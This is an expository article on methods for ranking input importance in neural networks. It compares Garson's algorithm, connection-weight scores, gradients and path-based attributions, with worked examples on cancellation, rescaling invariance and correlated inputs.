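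Both versions remain in use. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting* (2021), on radon levels in an underground laboratory, prints the version in which the output weights cancel. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* prints the version that keeps them. *Prediction of thermodynamic properties of aqueous carbohydrates solution* prints a third formula, which removes the signs of the incoming weights but not those of the output weights, so an input's "percentage" can be negative. The name "Garson's algorithm" therefore doesn't identify which formula a paper used.

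The choice can decide which input comes first. Ding and colleagues trained a network with six hidden units to predict how fast a pair of enzymes would remove a dye from water. They published all the weights along with three sets of scores:

| Input | Garson, output weights cancel | Garson, output weights kept | Connection-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ratio of the two enzymes | 20.94% | 54.99% | 28.01 |
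| dye concentration | 52.33% | 37.83% | 10.16 |
| product concentration | 26.73% | 7.19% | −3.64 |

The weights explain the reversal. One hidden unit has an output weight of 12.85, while those of the other five add up to only 1.37 in absolute value. The enzyme ratio accounts for 60% of the incoming weight at the dominant unit. The cancelling version counts all six units equally, and in three of the other five, the dye concentration accounts for more than three quarters of the incoming weight. Ding and colleagues reported the enzyme ratio as the most influential factor, but the formula they call the original would have ranked the dye concentration first.

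The cancelling version is hard to justify because it counts a hidden unit in full even when its output weight is 0.001 and it hardly affects the prediction. Keeping the output weights fixes that, but step 1 still discards the overall size of the incoming weights, so a unit with incoming weights of 0.02 and 0.01 gives its inputs the same shares as one with weights of 2 and 1.

Garson's algorithm also assumes a single hidden layer, and the NeuralNetTools function stops with an error if the network has more. *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation* extended the algorithm to two hidden layers.

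### Lost signs and cancelled routes

Both versions of Garson's score rank x₁ first in the example network, while the connection-weight score for x₁ is zero. The products of the weights along each path are 2 and −2 for x₁, and 1 and 2 for x₂. Garson's method uses their absolute values, which sum to 4 for x₁ and 3 for x₂ before any division. The connection-weight method keeps the signs, so the two products for x₁ cancel.

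The cancellation occurs when both hidden units are on, but not when only one is. The signed score adds up the paths as though every hidden unit were always on, so it misses effects that change direction. In an extreme case, the network y = relu(x) + relu(−x) computes the absolute value of x, so its output depends only on x, but the connection-weight score of x is 1 − 1 = 0.

Garson's score has the opposite flaw, because it counts opposing routes as though they reinforced each other. If two hidden units have identical incoming weights and biases, and output weights of 5 and −5, their contributions to the output cancel for every input. Garson's score still counts both, and with such large output weights they could dominate the ranking. Gradients don't support its ranking for the example network either. With independent, standard normal inputs, x₂ had the larger mean absolute gradient and the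 larger root-mean-square gradient.

Ignoring the signs of the weights seems to have affected the ranking of inputs in Mak and Blanning's own application. They asked 36 experienced MBA students whether a company should launch a new product under various conditions, and trained a network with seven inputs and three hidden units on the answers. Garson's and Yoon's measures both ranked the company's position in its industry first, but Yoon's ranked the cost of developing the market second, while Garson's ranked the company's financial strength second. Financial strength counted strongly against a launch through one hidden unit and strongly in favour through another. These effects offset each other in Yoon's measure, whereas Garson's adds their absolute sizes.

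Mak and Blanning also proposed their own measure, which multiplies each route by the average slope of its hidden unit. It gave the same top two inputs as Yoon's. Three methods that used no neural network instead ranked expected growth in demand first. Nobody knew the true importance of the inputs, so it was impossible to tell from the disagreement which methods were wrong.

Dropping the signs also hides the direction of an input's effect, even when no products cancel. *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* (2025) uses networks to estimate the concentrations of two similar chemicals, 2-NP and 4-NP, from two electric currents, one associated with each. For estimating 2-NP, Garson's method gave the 2-NP current a higher percentage of importance than the 4-NP current. In the published weights for the first three hidden units listed, every route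 from the 2-NP current has a positive product and every route from the 4-NP current has a negative one. Garson's percentages don't show that the two currents push the estimate in opposite directions.

### Comparing the scores with chance

Training starts from random weights, so even a useless input usually ends up with some weight on its connections. A score therefore needs a standard of comparison. *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial* points out that Garson's measure gives no indication of statistical significance, and describes a randomisation test that Olden and Jackson proposed in 2002 to supply one. The test works as follows:

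1. Train a network on the real data, keep a record of its random starting weights, and compute the scores.
2. Shuffle the targets among the cases, so that they no longer have any relation to the inputs.
3. Train a new network on the shuffled data from the same starting weights, and compute the scores again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Count how often a score from shuffled data is at least as far from zero as the real one.

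If this happens in 19 of 999 shuffled runs, the p-value is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.02, where the added ones stand for the real run. Starting every network from the same weights removes one source of chance differences between them.

The test works for single routes as well as for whole inputs. A researcher can delete the connections that don't differ from chance and study what remains. *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial* adds that two inputs interact if their weights into the same hidden unit have opposite signs. This rule is unreliable because a sigmoid unit that stays near the middle of its range is almost linear. It might compute roughly x₂ − x₁, where the weights have opposite signs but the inputs don't interact.

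Shuffling the targets breaks their relation to every input at once, so a significant score means only that the input has more weight than it would have if there had been nothing to learn. It does not mean that the input adds anything to the others. Garson's scores are also harder to test because they are percentages that must sum to 100%. With three inputs and shuffled targets, they will average about 33% each. If one input deserves 80% with the real targets, the other two must share 20%, and a useful input could easily score below its chance level. The signed score avoids this problem because it has no fixed total.

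### A simulation with known answers

Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared seven methods on real ecological data in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (2003). The methods included partial derivatives and one that used the connection weights. They concluded that partial derivatives did best, but they couldn't check this against the true importance of the inputs, which was unknown.

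Olden, Joy and Death (2004) responded with simulated data in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*. They defined the numerical relationships between the variables, so they knew the correct ranking of the inputs in advance. They then tested the same seven methods, along with the connection-weight score, by measuring how similar each method's ranking was to the true one.

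The connection-weight score reached an average similarity of 0.92, while the other methods, including partial derivatives, scored between 0.28 and 0.74. Only the connection-weight score consistently ranked all the inputs correctly. The others identified the first few at best. Garson's algorithm came last, although it was the most widely used method in ecology.

Discarding the signs of the weights could account for much of Garson's poor result. An unimportant input tends to keep small weights of both signs from the random initialization. These largely cancel in a signed sum, but they add up when the signs are discarded.

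The success of the signed score is less impressive if the relationships in the data are linear. Suppose the target is 3x₁ + x₂. A network of sigmoid units can fit this by keeping every unit near the middle of its range, where the slope is about 0.25. The output is then approximately

constant + 0.25 · (score₁ · x₁ + score₂ · x₂),

so the scores must come out near 12 and 4, which is the correct ratio of 3 to 1. If the activation functions are exactly linear, the agreement is exact, and *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* notes that the contributions can then be read directly from the model's linear coefficients. An ordinary linear regression would have found the same coefficients with less trouble.

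A curved target, such as x₁² + 0.5x₂, is a harder test. If x₁ is as often negative as positive, a network can fit the curve with pairs of hidden units that respond to x₁ in opposite directions. The products of their weights cancel, so x₁ may score close to zero even though it is the more important input. Olden and colleagues write that their results generalise to other data. That seems reasonable for nearly linear targets, but people mostly choose neural networks for targets that are strongly nonlinear.

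Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, ignored the weights. Instead, they randomised one input after another and looked at how the network's output changed. De Oña and Garrido (2014), in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, report that this worked about as well as the connection-weight score on ecological data. It also works for curved relationships, since it depends only on how the network's output responds to its inputs.

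### Rankings that change with the training

Most users want a ranking that reflects the data, not only one set of weights. Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa (2000), in *Influence of Weight-Decay Training in Input Selection Methods*, tested whether sixteen methods provide this. They used seven real classification problems and added one input of pure random numbers to each. They rescaled every input to run from 0 to 1, because path weights, like gradients, depend on units. For each method, they removed inputs one after another, starting with the lowest-ranked, and trained new networks on the rest. They considered a ranking good if it gave high accuracy with few inputs, so the test measured predictive value.

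Two of the sixteen methods took account of weights throughout the network, and they tied for fifth place and came fourteenth, respectively. Two simpler methods that used the size of the weights directly came second and third, so following the weights to the output brought no clear advantage. The top-ranked method set each input to a fixed value and measured how much worse the network performed, without using the weights. The method that came last worked on the same principle, so the details evidently matter as much as the general idea.

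They also repeated everything with weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights. Other researchers had recommended it for this purpose because it should shrink the weights of irrelevant inputs, but it tended to help the worst methods and harm several of the better ones. On one dataset, seven methods that had given different results without weight decay gave the same accuracy and number of inputs with it.

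The random starting weights alone can change how a network's inputs rank. De Oña and Garrido trained 50 networks on a survey in which 858 bus passengers in Granada rated twelve aspects of the service, such as frequency, speed and cleanliness. The networks had six hidden units each and differed only in their starting weights. De Oña and Garrido then scored the inputs by four methods. With the connection-weight score and with partial derivatives, any of the twelve aspects could receive a relative importance anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending on the network. The other two methods, which varied the inputs and measured the change in output, were steadier for some aspects, but their rankings also changed a lot from network to network.

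The derivatives in the retraining experiment by Pizarroso and colleagues were far steadier, but that experiment used three independent inputs and data with very little noise. In the bus survey, the same people gave all twelve ratings, and a passenger who is pleased with one aspect of a service is probably pleased with others. Correlated inputs may therefore partly explain the difference, but so may noisy answers and the larger number of inputs, and the survey cannot separate these causes.

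De Oña and Garrido dealt with this by averaging the scores over all 50 networks. The four methods then gave similar rankings, which also agreed with earlier analyses of the same survey that used other techniques. Averaging makes sense for finding out what passengers care about, but it doesn't help explain the predictions of one particular network, which the average may not describe at all.

Luíza da Costa, Dias de Lima and Barbosa (2021), in *Evaluation of feature selection methods based on artificial neural network weights*, examined stability more generally by treating the rankings from differently initialised networks as votes and checking how well the votes agreed. The methods of Garson, Olden and Yoon were all fairly stable on artificial datasets but much less stable on real ones. This is another reason for caution about the 2004 simulation, since a method that does well on artificial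 data can still give unreliable rankings on real data.

### Different weights, same predictions

Some of this instability would remain even if every network made the same predictions, because completely different sets of weights can produce the same model. Wendy Czika of the software company SAS made this point on the company's forum when a user, rboire, asked how to rank inputs by adding up their weights. She said SAS did not generally advise the method and, for other objections, pointed to a page on measuring importance that Warren Sarle wrote at SAS. Her colleague Brett Wujek suggested training a decision tree to imitate the network's outputs and reading the importance of the inputs from the tree.

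A small example shows how serious Czika's objection is. Compare these two networks:

- y = relu(x)
- y = relu(x + 10) + relu(−x) − 10

Both networks give 3 when x = 3 and 0 when x = −4 (in the second, 6 + 4 − 10 = 0). They agree for every x from −10 upwards, so no one could tell them apart using data from that range. But the connection-weight score of x is 1 in the first network and 1 − 1 = 0 in the second. If another input had a score of 0.5, x would rank above it only in the first network. The gradients of the two networks are the same throughout the range, 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x.

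## When do gradients and path weights agree?

The gradient and the connection-weight score both multiply weights along the routes from an input to the output. The gradient also multiplies by the slope of each activation function on the route, which is the only reason the two scores can differ.

### One sum over routes

Multiplying out the matrix product for the gradient gives one term for every way of choosing a unit in each layer, which means one term for every route:

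∂y/∂xᵢ = Σ over routes from xᵢ to y of (product of the weights) × (product of the slopes).

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the gradient in this form.

In a linear network, where φ(z) = z, every slope is 1 and the gradient equals the connection-weight score for every case. In a ReLU network, the product of the slopes along a route is 1 if every hidden unit on the route is active, and 0 otherwise. The gradient is therefore the connection-weight score computed over only the active routes.

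In the example network at (1, 2), all four routes are active, so the gradient is (0, 3), the same as the connection-weight score. At (2, 1), h₂ is off and only the two routes through h₁ remain, with products of 2 and 1, so the gradient is (2, 1).

Without biases, the active routes, each multiplied by its input, add up to the output, which is why gradient times input totaled exactly 5 at (2, 1). A unit's bias starts a shorter route, which *Playing the network backward* (2026) calls a stub path. These routes contribute to the output but don't start at an input, so gradient times input leaves them out.

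### Putting the average slope back

Mak and Blanning noticed that the measures of Yoon and Garson both leave out the rate of change across the hidden units. They put it back as an average. If sₖ is the mean of φ′(zₖ) over the training cases, their score is

scoreᵢ = v₁s₁w₁ᵢ + v₂s₂w₂ᵢ + …,

which they then divide by the total of the absolute scores. They call this an approximation, partly because their network's output passes through a final sigmoid, whose slope also varies from case to case. But for the total that enters that sigmoid, the formula is exact. With one hidden layer, φ′(zₖ) is the only factor that varies between cases, so averaging it gives the mean gradient.

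When the inputs of the example network follow normal distributions with mean zero, each hidden unit is on in half of all cases, so its average slope is 0.5. The gradient scores are therefore 0 and 1.5, half the connection-weight scores of 0 and 3.

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, the mean gradient is half the connection-weight score for any data symmetric around zero, not just normally distributed data. Reversing the sign of every input turns off each hidden unit that was on and turns on each that was off, so the gradients at two opposite points add up to the connection-weight score. In the example network, the gradients are (2, 1) at the input (2, 1) and (−2, 2) at the input (−2, −1), which add up to (0, 3).

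With biases, the same is true only of opposite points far enough from zero. This is why two networks can make the same predictions on all real cases but have different connection-weight scores. The pair that agreed from −10 upwards have different scores because their slopes differ far below −10, where there are no data.

The two scores can rank the inputs differently when some hidden units are on more often than others. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, with means of 5 and 3.2 and standard deviations of 1. Then h₁ is almost always on, and h₂ is on in about 10% of cases. The mean gradient is about (1.8, 1.2), which ranks x₁ first, but the connection-weight score is still (0, 3), which ranks x₂ first.

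Mak and Blanning also split their score by hidden unit, which shows some effects that are not visible in the total. In their product-launch network, the two hidden units with opposite effects for financial strength also had opposite effects for the company's position in its industry. They interpreted one unit as an industry leader short of money and the other as a rich newcomer.

Average slopes are less reliable in deeper networks, because the average of a product does not generally equal the product of the averages. In the two-layer version of the example network, g₂ = relu(h₂) is active exactly when h₂ is active. With zero-mean normal inputs, a path through both is active half the time, but multiplying their average slopes of 1/2 gives 1/4.

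### Absolute weights as an upper limit

Scores that discard signs have a looser connection to the gradient. Steppe (1994), in *Feature and Model Selection in Feedforward Neural Networks*, proved that an input's mean absolute gradient cannot exceed a weighted sum of the absolute weights leading out of it. For a network with one output, the limit is

|v₁|s₁|w₁ᵢ| + |v₂|s₂|w₂ᵢ| + …

In the example network with independent standard normal inputs, the limit is 2 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂, while the actual values are 1.20 and 1.50. The limit is exact for x₂, whose routes both have positive products. It is too high for x₁, whose routes cancel when both units are on, so the limit ranks x₁ above x₂ when the actual values rank x₂ higher.

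With a single hidden unit, there are no separate paths from an input to cancel each other, so the absolute weights and the mean absolute gradients are in the same proportion. Steppe compared the two measures on three artificial classification problems, each with one informative input and one input of pure noise, averaging over 30 networks. The weight-based scores used only the weights leading out of each input. With one hidden unit, both measures gave about the same ratio of the informative input's score to the noise input's. With more hidden units than the problem needed, the weight-based ratio was always smaller, because the weights on the noise input grew faster than those on the informative one.

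### A change that leaves the function intact

A score that describes what a network computes should not change when the weights change but the function stays the same. This is easy to test in ReLU networks. Because relu(cz) = c·relu(z) for any positive c, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves every output unchanged. In *Path-conditioned training*, Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) use this rescaling to make networks train faster, and note that it also preserves the product of the weights along each path.

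In the example network, multiplying the incoming weights of h₂ by 10 gives relu(−10x₁ + 10x₂), and dividing its output weight by 10 gives 0.2. The scores for (x₁, x₂) are then:

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| gradient at (1, 2) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| connection-weight score | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Garson, output weights kept | 55.6%, 44.4% | 63.9%, 36.1% |
| Garson, output weights cancel | 58.3%, 41.7% | 58.3%, 41.7% |

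The version of Garson's score that keeps the output weights fails the test because it discards the overall size of a unit's incoming weights but keeps the size of its output weight. The score for x₁ moves towards 66.7% with larger multipliers and towards 50% with smaller ones, even though all these networks make the same predictions.

The cancelling version passes, but only because it ignores the output weights altogether.

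Sigmoid units, common in Garson's day, do not have this exact symmetry. They come close to it near the middle of their range, where the sigmoid is almost a straight line, so they still have the problem there.

### Other choices of slope

Ancona and colleagues show that several other attribution methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT, use the same sum over routes but replace the slope with another quantity. LRP works backwards through the network, dividing the output among the units of each layer in turn. DeepLIFT does the same with the difference between the output and its value at a baseline.

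| Method | Factor for hidden unit k |
|---|---|
| connection-weight score | 1 |
| gradient | φ′(zₖ) |
| Mak and Blanning | mean of φ′(zₖ) over the training cases |
| LRP | φ(zₖ)/zₖ |
| DeepLIFT | (φ(zₖ) − φ(z′ₖ))/(zₖ − z′ₖ) |

Here z′ₖ is the unit's total at the baseline. LRP then multiplies the sum by the input, and DeepLIFT multiplies it by the difference between the input and the baseline.

For a ReLU, φ(z)/z equals the slope, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input. For a sigmoid, φ(z)/z can be far larger than the slope. At z = 0.01 it is about 50, while the slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to give meaningful scores for sigmoid networks.

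DeepLIFT's factor is the average slope between the baseline and the input. In the example network at (2, 1), with a baseline of (0, 1), the total of h₂ falls from 1 to −1, so its factor is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 0.5. The score for x₁ is 2·(2 − 2·0.5) = 2, which matches its contribution.

### Looking at the routes themselves

Each of these methods gives only the total over all paths. Recent work has tried to examine the paths directly, which is difficult because there are so many. Lebeurrier and colleagues put the number in ResNet18, a fairly small image network, at around 10⁵³.

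Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, give each route a share of integrated gradients. In the example network, when the input moves from (0, 1) to (2, 1), the route from x₁ through h₁ contributes 4 and the one through h₂ contributes −2, which add up to the output's rise of 2. Their search method finds the strongest routes without listing every route, and it ran on a laptop for a network with about 10²⁸ routes.

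In an MLP that recognises handwritten digits, one unit in the first hidden layer was strongly active for images of a 3 but added little to the score for "3". Its 16,384 routes to that score included large positive and negative contributions that cancelled. These were about as large as the contributions for the digits 8 and 9, where the unit had a strong net effect.

Another approach is to look for a small sub-network that carries the important information. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) shows that removing units while keeping the output the same isn't enough to find one, because removing a unit can switch on another that it had been suppressing. In the two-layer version of the example network at (−1, 3), g₁ = relu(1 − 4) is off, but it switches on if h₂ is removed. Khakzar and colleagues built a pruning method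 to exploit this. On 1,000 photographs, about 69% of the units it kept had been off in the original network, so routes through those units had played no part in the original prediction.

They recommend choosing units by their contribution to the output instead, which gives inactive units a score of zero. The gradient of the resulting sub-network, which they call the pathway gradient, includes only paths through the chosen units.

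Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, instead count some routes that are slightly inactive. Their method, first called excitation pullbacks and now soft pullbacks, doesn't change the network's predictions. In the backward pass that scores the inputs, it replaces the ReLU's slope of 0 or 1 with the probability that a normal variable with mean zₖ and standard deviation τ is positive. They use τ = 0.6 for ReLUs.

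At (1.1, 1) in the example network, h₂ is only just off, with a total of −0.1. Its factor is 0.43, and the scores are (1.13, 1.87), compared with a gradient of (2, 1). Changing τ moves the method between the two families. A very small τ gives the ordinary gradient, while a very large τ brings every factor close to one half and the result close to half the connection-weight score.

Satkiewicz and colleagues compared pullbacks with gradients in four kinds of explanation, using three image networks and five measures of quality. Pullbacks did better in 46 of the 60 comparisons and worse in 7, with 7 inconclusive. One measure, infidelity, is the error in using the scores to predict how altering patches of an image will change the output. On ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet18, infidelity was 83.3 with gradients and 6.0 with pullbacks.

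They suggest that networks organise much of their computation along strongly active routes, but the evidence is indirect. Soft factors imitate averaging over nearby inputs, which might reduce the infidelity regardless of what the routes do. However, SmoothGrad also averages over nearby inputs and only reduced the infidelity to 66.9. The result also depends on τ, since halving it to 0.3 raised the infidelity from 6.0 to 25.5. They leave a direct study of the routes to future work.

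### Where the data come in

*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) separates a ReLU network into the products of weights along its paths and the pattern of active paths, and only the pattern depends on the inputs. Path-weight scores use only the products, while the gradient uses both. Neither formula contains the covariance of the inputs, although correlations may have affected the weights during training.

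Suppose the two inputs of the example network have a correlation of 0.9 instead of 0, but still have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each hidden unit is still on in half of all cases, so the mean gradient is still (0, 1.5). The mean absolute gradient for x₂ stays at 1.50, but for x₁ it falls from 1.20 to 1.05 because the two units are now on together more often and their effects cancel in more cases.

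## What goes wrong when inputs move together?

A partial derivative is well defined whether or not the inputs are correlated, and path-weight scores need no data. The common complaint that these scores assume uncorrelated inputs is therefore inexact.

The assumption comes in when someone reads the score as importance, and it has two parts:

- Moving this input while the others stay fixed is a change worth asking about.
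- The training data constrained how the network responds to that change.

*Collinearity*, a 2012 review for ecologists by Dormann, Elith and colleagues, gives examples that help to separate whether a question is worth asking from whether the data can answer it. One is predicting plant growth from temperature and rainfall. If the hot places in the data were always dry, the data can't show what heat does by itself. Yet someone planning for a climate that gets hotter with no change in rainfall has a good reason to ask.

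Their other example is a butterfly larva that grows faster in warm weather, partly because warmth speeds its development and partly because its food plant grows more leaves. With enough data, a model could learn the effect of warmth at a fixed level of plant growth. But someone who wants to know what a warm summer does to the larvae needs both inputs to change, so only the first part fails here.

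Both parts depend on whether the data support extends along the axis in question, which correlation does not quite test. An input and its square can be uncorrelated, yet if x₂ = x₁² in every case, any small change in x₁ also changes x₂. The functions x₂ and x₁² then make identical predictions but have different gradients, (0, 1) and (2x₁, 0).

### Directions that training leaves open

The simplest case is two inputs that are exact copies, such as thermometer readings x₁ and x₂ that have always matched. Each network below has one hidden unit with an output weight of 1, so its connection-weight scores equal its gradient wherever the unit is on.

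| Network | Gradient | Garson score | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (1.1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relu(3x₁) | (3, 0) | 100%, 0% | 3 | 3.3 |
| relu(3x₂) | (0, 3) | 0%, 100% | 3 | 3 |
| relu(1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂) | (1.5, 1.5) | 50%, 50% | 3 | 3.15 |
| relu(10x₁ − 7x₂) | (10, −7) | 59%, 41% | 3 | 4 |

Whenever both thermometers read t, all four networks output relu(3t). The data determine the sum of the two weights, which must be 3, but not their difference. More data of the same kind would not help, because x₁ would still equal x₂.

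The gradients are still correct about the networks. If the first thermometer drifts upwards by 0.1, the last network's output rises by a full unit, and an engineer worried about faulty sensors would want to know that. But the scores can't show which thermometer is more closely related to the target, since the two are related to it in exactly the same way. (A negative weight on an input that rises with the target isn't always an accident, since a suppressor can earn one by cancelling noise in another input.)

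The difference between the weights depends on how training started. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of the loss L with respect to that weight. For hidden unit k, these derivatives are

∂L/∂wₖ₁ = (∂L/∂zₖ) · x₁  and  ∂L/∂wₖ₂ = (∂L/∂zₖ) · x₂.

The gradients for the two weights are equal because x₁ = x₂. Both weights change by the same amount at every step, so their difference stays at its random initial value throughout training.

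For example, suppose the target is relu(3t) and the network is relu(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). If the weights start at (0.8, −0.4), their sum has to rise by 2.6, so each rises by 1.3 and they finish at (2.1, 0.9). If they start at (−0.2, 1.0), each rises by 1.1 and they finish at (0.9, 2.1). The two networks predict equally well, but their weights rank the inputs in opposite orders.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a general version of this. They considered networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and fixed output weights, trained on data that never vary in ℓ of the d possible directions. The first-layer weights keep their starting values in those ℓ directions. With a standard random start, the part of the input gradient that points along them has a length of at least

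√( (k/m) · (ℓ/d) / 2 ),

where k of the m hidden units are on. If half the units are on and the data leave half the directions unused, that is about 0.35, however many inputs there are. The result holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), which is 99.8% for 100 unused directions but only 6% for one. The theorem is therefore informative about images and other long inputs, and says almost nothing about two thermometers, although the argument about the weights applies to both.

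Real data usually vary at least slightly in every direction, but in many directions they vary very little. Melamed and colleagues found that 86 directions account for 90% of the variance in a standard set of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each.

### What a penalty on the weights does

Weight decay shrinks the difference between the two thermometers' weights. With a penalty of ½λ times the sum of the squared weights, each training step also subtracts ηλw from every weight w, where η is the step size. The updates from the data are still equal for both thermometers' weights, so each step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηλ. After T steps, (1 − ηλ)ᵀ of the difference remains. With η = λ = 0.01, 37% remains after 10,000 steps and 0.7% after 50,000. Melamed and colleagues proved that an upper limit on the gradient in the unused directions shrinks by the same factor. Starting from smaller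 weights also lowers that limit.

The penalty favours an equal split because, among pairs of weights that add up to 3, the sum of squares is smallest at (1.5, 1.5). It is 4.5 there, 9 at (3, 0) and 149 at (10, −7).

For linear models, Zou and Hastie (2005) proved in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* that identical inputs receive identical coefficients under any strictly convex penalty, such as the squared penalty. The lasso, which penalises absolute values, lacks this property. Its penalty is 3 for both of the coefficient pairs (3, 0) and (1.5, 1.5), so it does not distinguish between them, though it does rule out (10, −7), whose penalty is 17. With a group of highly correlated inputs, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the others.

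An equal split is easier to reproduce than a random one, but the data support it no better. If x₁ causes the target and x₂ only copies x₁, the causal effects are 3 and 0, and weight decay moves the network away from those values. Averaging the scores over many networks, as De Oña and Garrido did for the bus survey, has the same limitation, because the random differences cancel and two exact copies get equal average scores whichever one is the cause.

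*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) shows that explanations can be altered almost completely while predictions on real data stay the same.

### Inputs that are nearly copies

Linear regression shows what happens between exact copies and unrelated inputs. It models the target as β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ plus noise, and its coefficients are also its gradient. If both inputs are standardised and have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated coefficient over repeated samples is

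σ² / (n · (1 − r²)),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and n is the number of cases. The factor 1 − r² is the share of x₁'s variance that x₂ can't predict. Only that share is informative about what x₁ does when x₂ stays fixed. For 100 cases and σ = 1, the typical errors are:

| Correlation | Variance of x₁ not shared with x₂ | Variance of each coefficient multiplied by | Standard error of each coefficient | Standard error of their sum |
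|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 5.3 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 50 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

If both true coefficients are 0.5 and the correlation is 0.99, x₁ will get a negative coefficient in about a quarter of samples of 100 cases, but the sum of the coefficients will almost always be close to 1. As with exact copies, the data determine the combined effect much better than how it is split between the inputs. The split can't be learned at all from exact copies, but here it can be learned with enough data. Increasing the sample from 100 to 10,000 cases reduces the standard error of each coefficient from 0.71 to 0.07.

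The multiplier 1/(1 − r²) is called the variance inflation factor. With more than two inputs, r² becomes the share of one input's variance that the others together predict. This share can be large even when every pairwise correlation is moderate. The proportions of sand, silt and clay in soil, for example, add up to 100%. If the three have equal variance, each pair has a correlation of only −0.5, but any two determine the third, so the inflation factor is infinite.

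Dormann and colleagues list a factor above 10 as a common warning level. They also tested 23 methods of handling correlated inputs on 4,000 simulated datasets, and found that a pairwise correlation above 0.7 was a reasonable sign of serious distortion. At 0.7 the variance has only doubled, so the mathematics doesn't change suddenly at that threshold.

These formulas apply only loosely to MLPs, because training often stops before the network reaches the best possible fit. Suppose the same linear model, with a correlation of 0.99, is trained by gradient descent on half the mean squared error with a step size of 0.1. Each step removes about 20% of the remaining error in the sum of the coefficients but only 0.1% of the error in their difference. The sum's error falls to 1% of its initial value in about 20 steps, while the difference needs about 4,600. The split between the two coefficients therefore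 stays close to its random start if training stops early, and depends on the noise in the sample if training runs long.

Dormann and colleagues write that machine-learning models are also sensitive to small changes in the data and spread their contributions over groups of correlated inputs.

A badly determined split does little harm to predictions until the correlation changes. In the simulations by Dormann and colleagues, every method predicted worse on test data whose correlations differed from those in the training data. Such changes are common. In four American cities, the correlation between daily temperature and rainfall shifted by as much as 0.2 over the decades, and sometimes changed sign. A large gradient in a direction the data hardly covered is a useful warning that predictions could go badly wrong if the correlation changes.

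### Ten copies of the decisive input

Even when the split is stable, it can hide how much a quantity matters. Suppose the target is 3s + 0.5u, where s and u are independent and standardised, and the dataset has one column for u and ten near-copies of s. With light weight decay, each copy gets a weight of about 0.3, while u gets 0.5. Both gradients and connection weights then rank u first, although s accounts for 97% of the target's variance.

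This is the usual outcome in ridge regression, linear regression with a squared penalty. *Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies* gives the rule that k identical inputs each get 1/k of the coefficient that one of them would get alone. If the penalty strength is the same in both cases, each share is slightly larger than 1/k, because spreading the total over k weights reduces the penalty and lets the total grow.

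A researcher who dropped every input that scored below 0.4 would lose all ten copies and keep u. Dropping one input at a time and retraining is safer, because when only five copies are left, each has a weight of about 0.6 and u is the next input dropped.

Without weight decay, the copies don't share the credit evenly. For example, a single hidden unit might have ten exact copies of s as its only inputs, an output weight of 1, and starting weights with a standard deviation of 1/√10, as in the theorem by Melamed and colleagues. To reach a total of 3, the weights must average 0.3, but they keep their starting differences, which are also typically about 0.3. About one weight in six therefore ends up negative, even though every copy rises with the target.

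At the other extreme, one input can receive all the attribution because it makes a correlated input unnecessary. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* describes a network that predicted whether a molecule would act on a biological target. Several carbon atoms in one molecule received the same attribution, 0.0043, although they were bonded to different atoms. The paper traces this to the network's design, which had too few layers to combine each atom fully with its surroundings. It suggests that the network still predicted well because an atom's type is so closely correlated with its surroundings that the network hardly needed information about the surroundings. If so, the identical attributions reflect the network's design and are not evidence that a carbon atom's neighbours are chemically irrelevant.

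The scores of 0.3 correctly measure sensitivity, but it is a mistake to treat each column as a separate quantity in the world. Dormann and colleagues mention using a springtail's weight, body length and jumping-organ length to predict how far this tiny animal can leap. All three inputs measure body size. Dormann and colleagues recommend that a researcher who keeps only one input from such a group rename it to show that it also stands for the others.

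### Changes that arrive through another input

The third problem would remain even if training had found the true function exactly. In the example network, the mean gradient stays at (0, 1.5) when the correlation between the inputs rises from 0 to 0.9, but what we can infer about the output from x₁ changes completely.

Imagine forecasting the output from x₁ alone with a straight line. For normally distributed inputs with a standard deviation of 1, the slope of the best line is

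mean of ∂y/∂x₁ + r · mean of ∂y/∂x₂ = 0 + 1.5r.

The slope is 0 when the inputs are independent and 1.35 when their correlation is 0.9. When they are correlated, a value of x₁ that is one unit higher usually comes with a second input that is 0.9 units higher, which raises the output. The gradient for x₁ does not include this contribution from the second input. Its mean absolute value even falls, so anyone who used it to measure association would conclude that x₁ had become less important.

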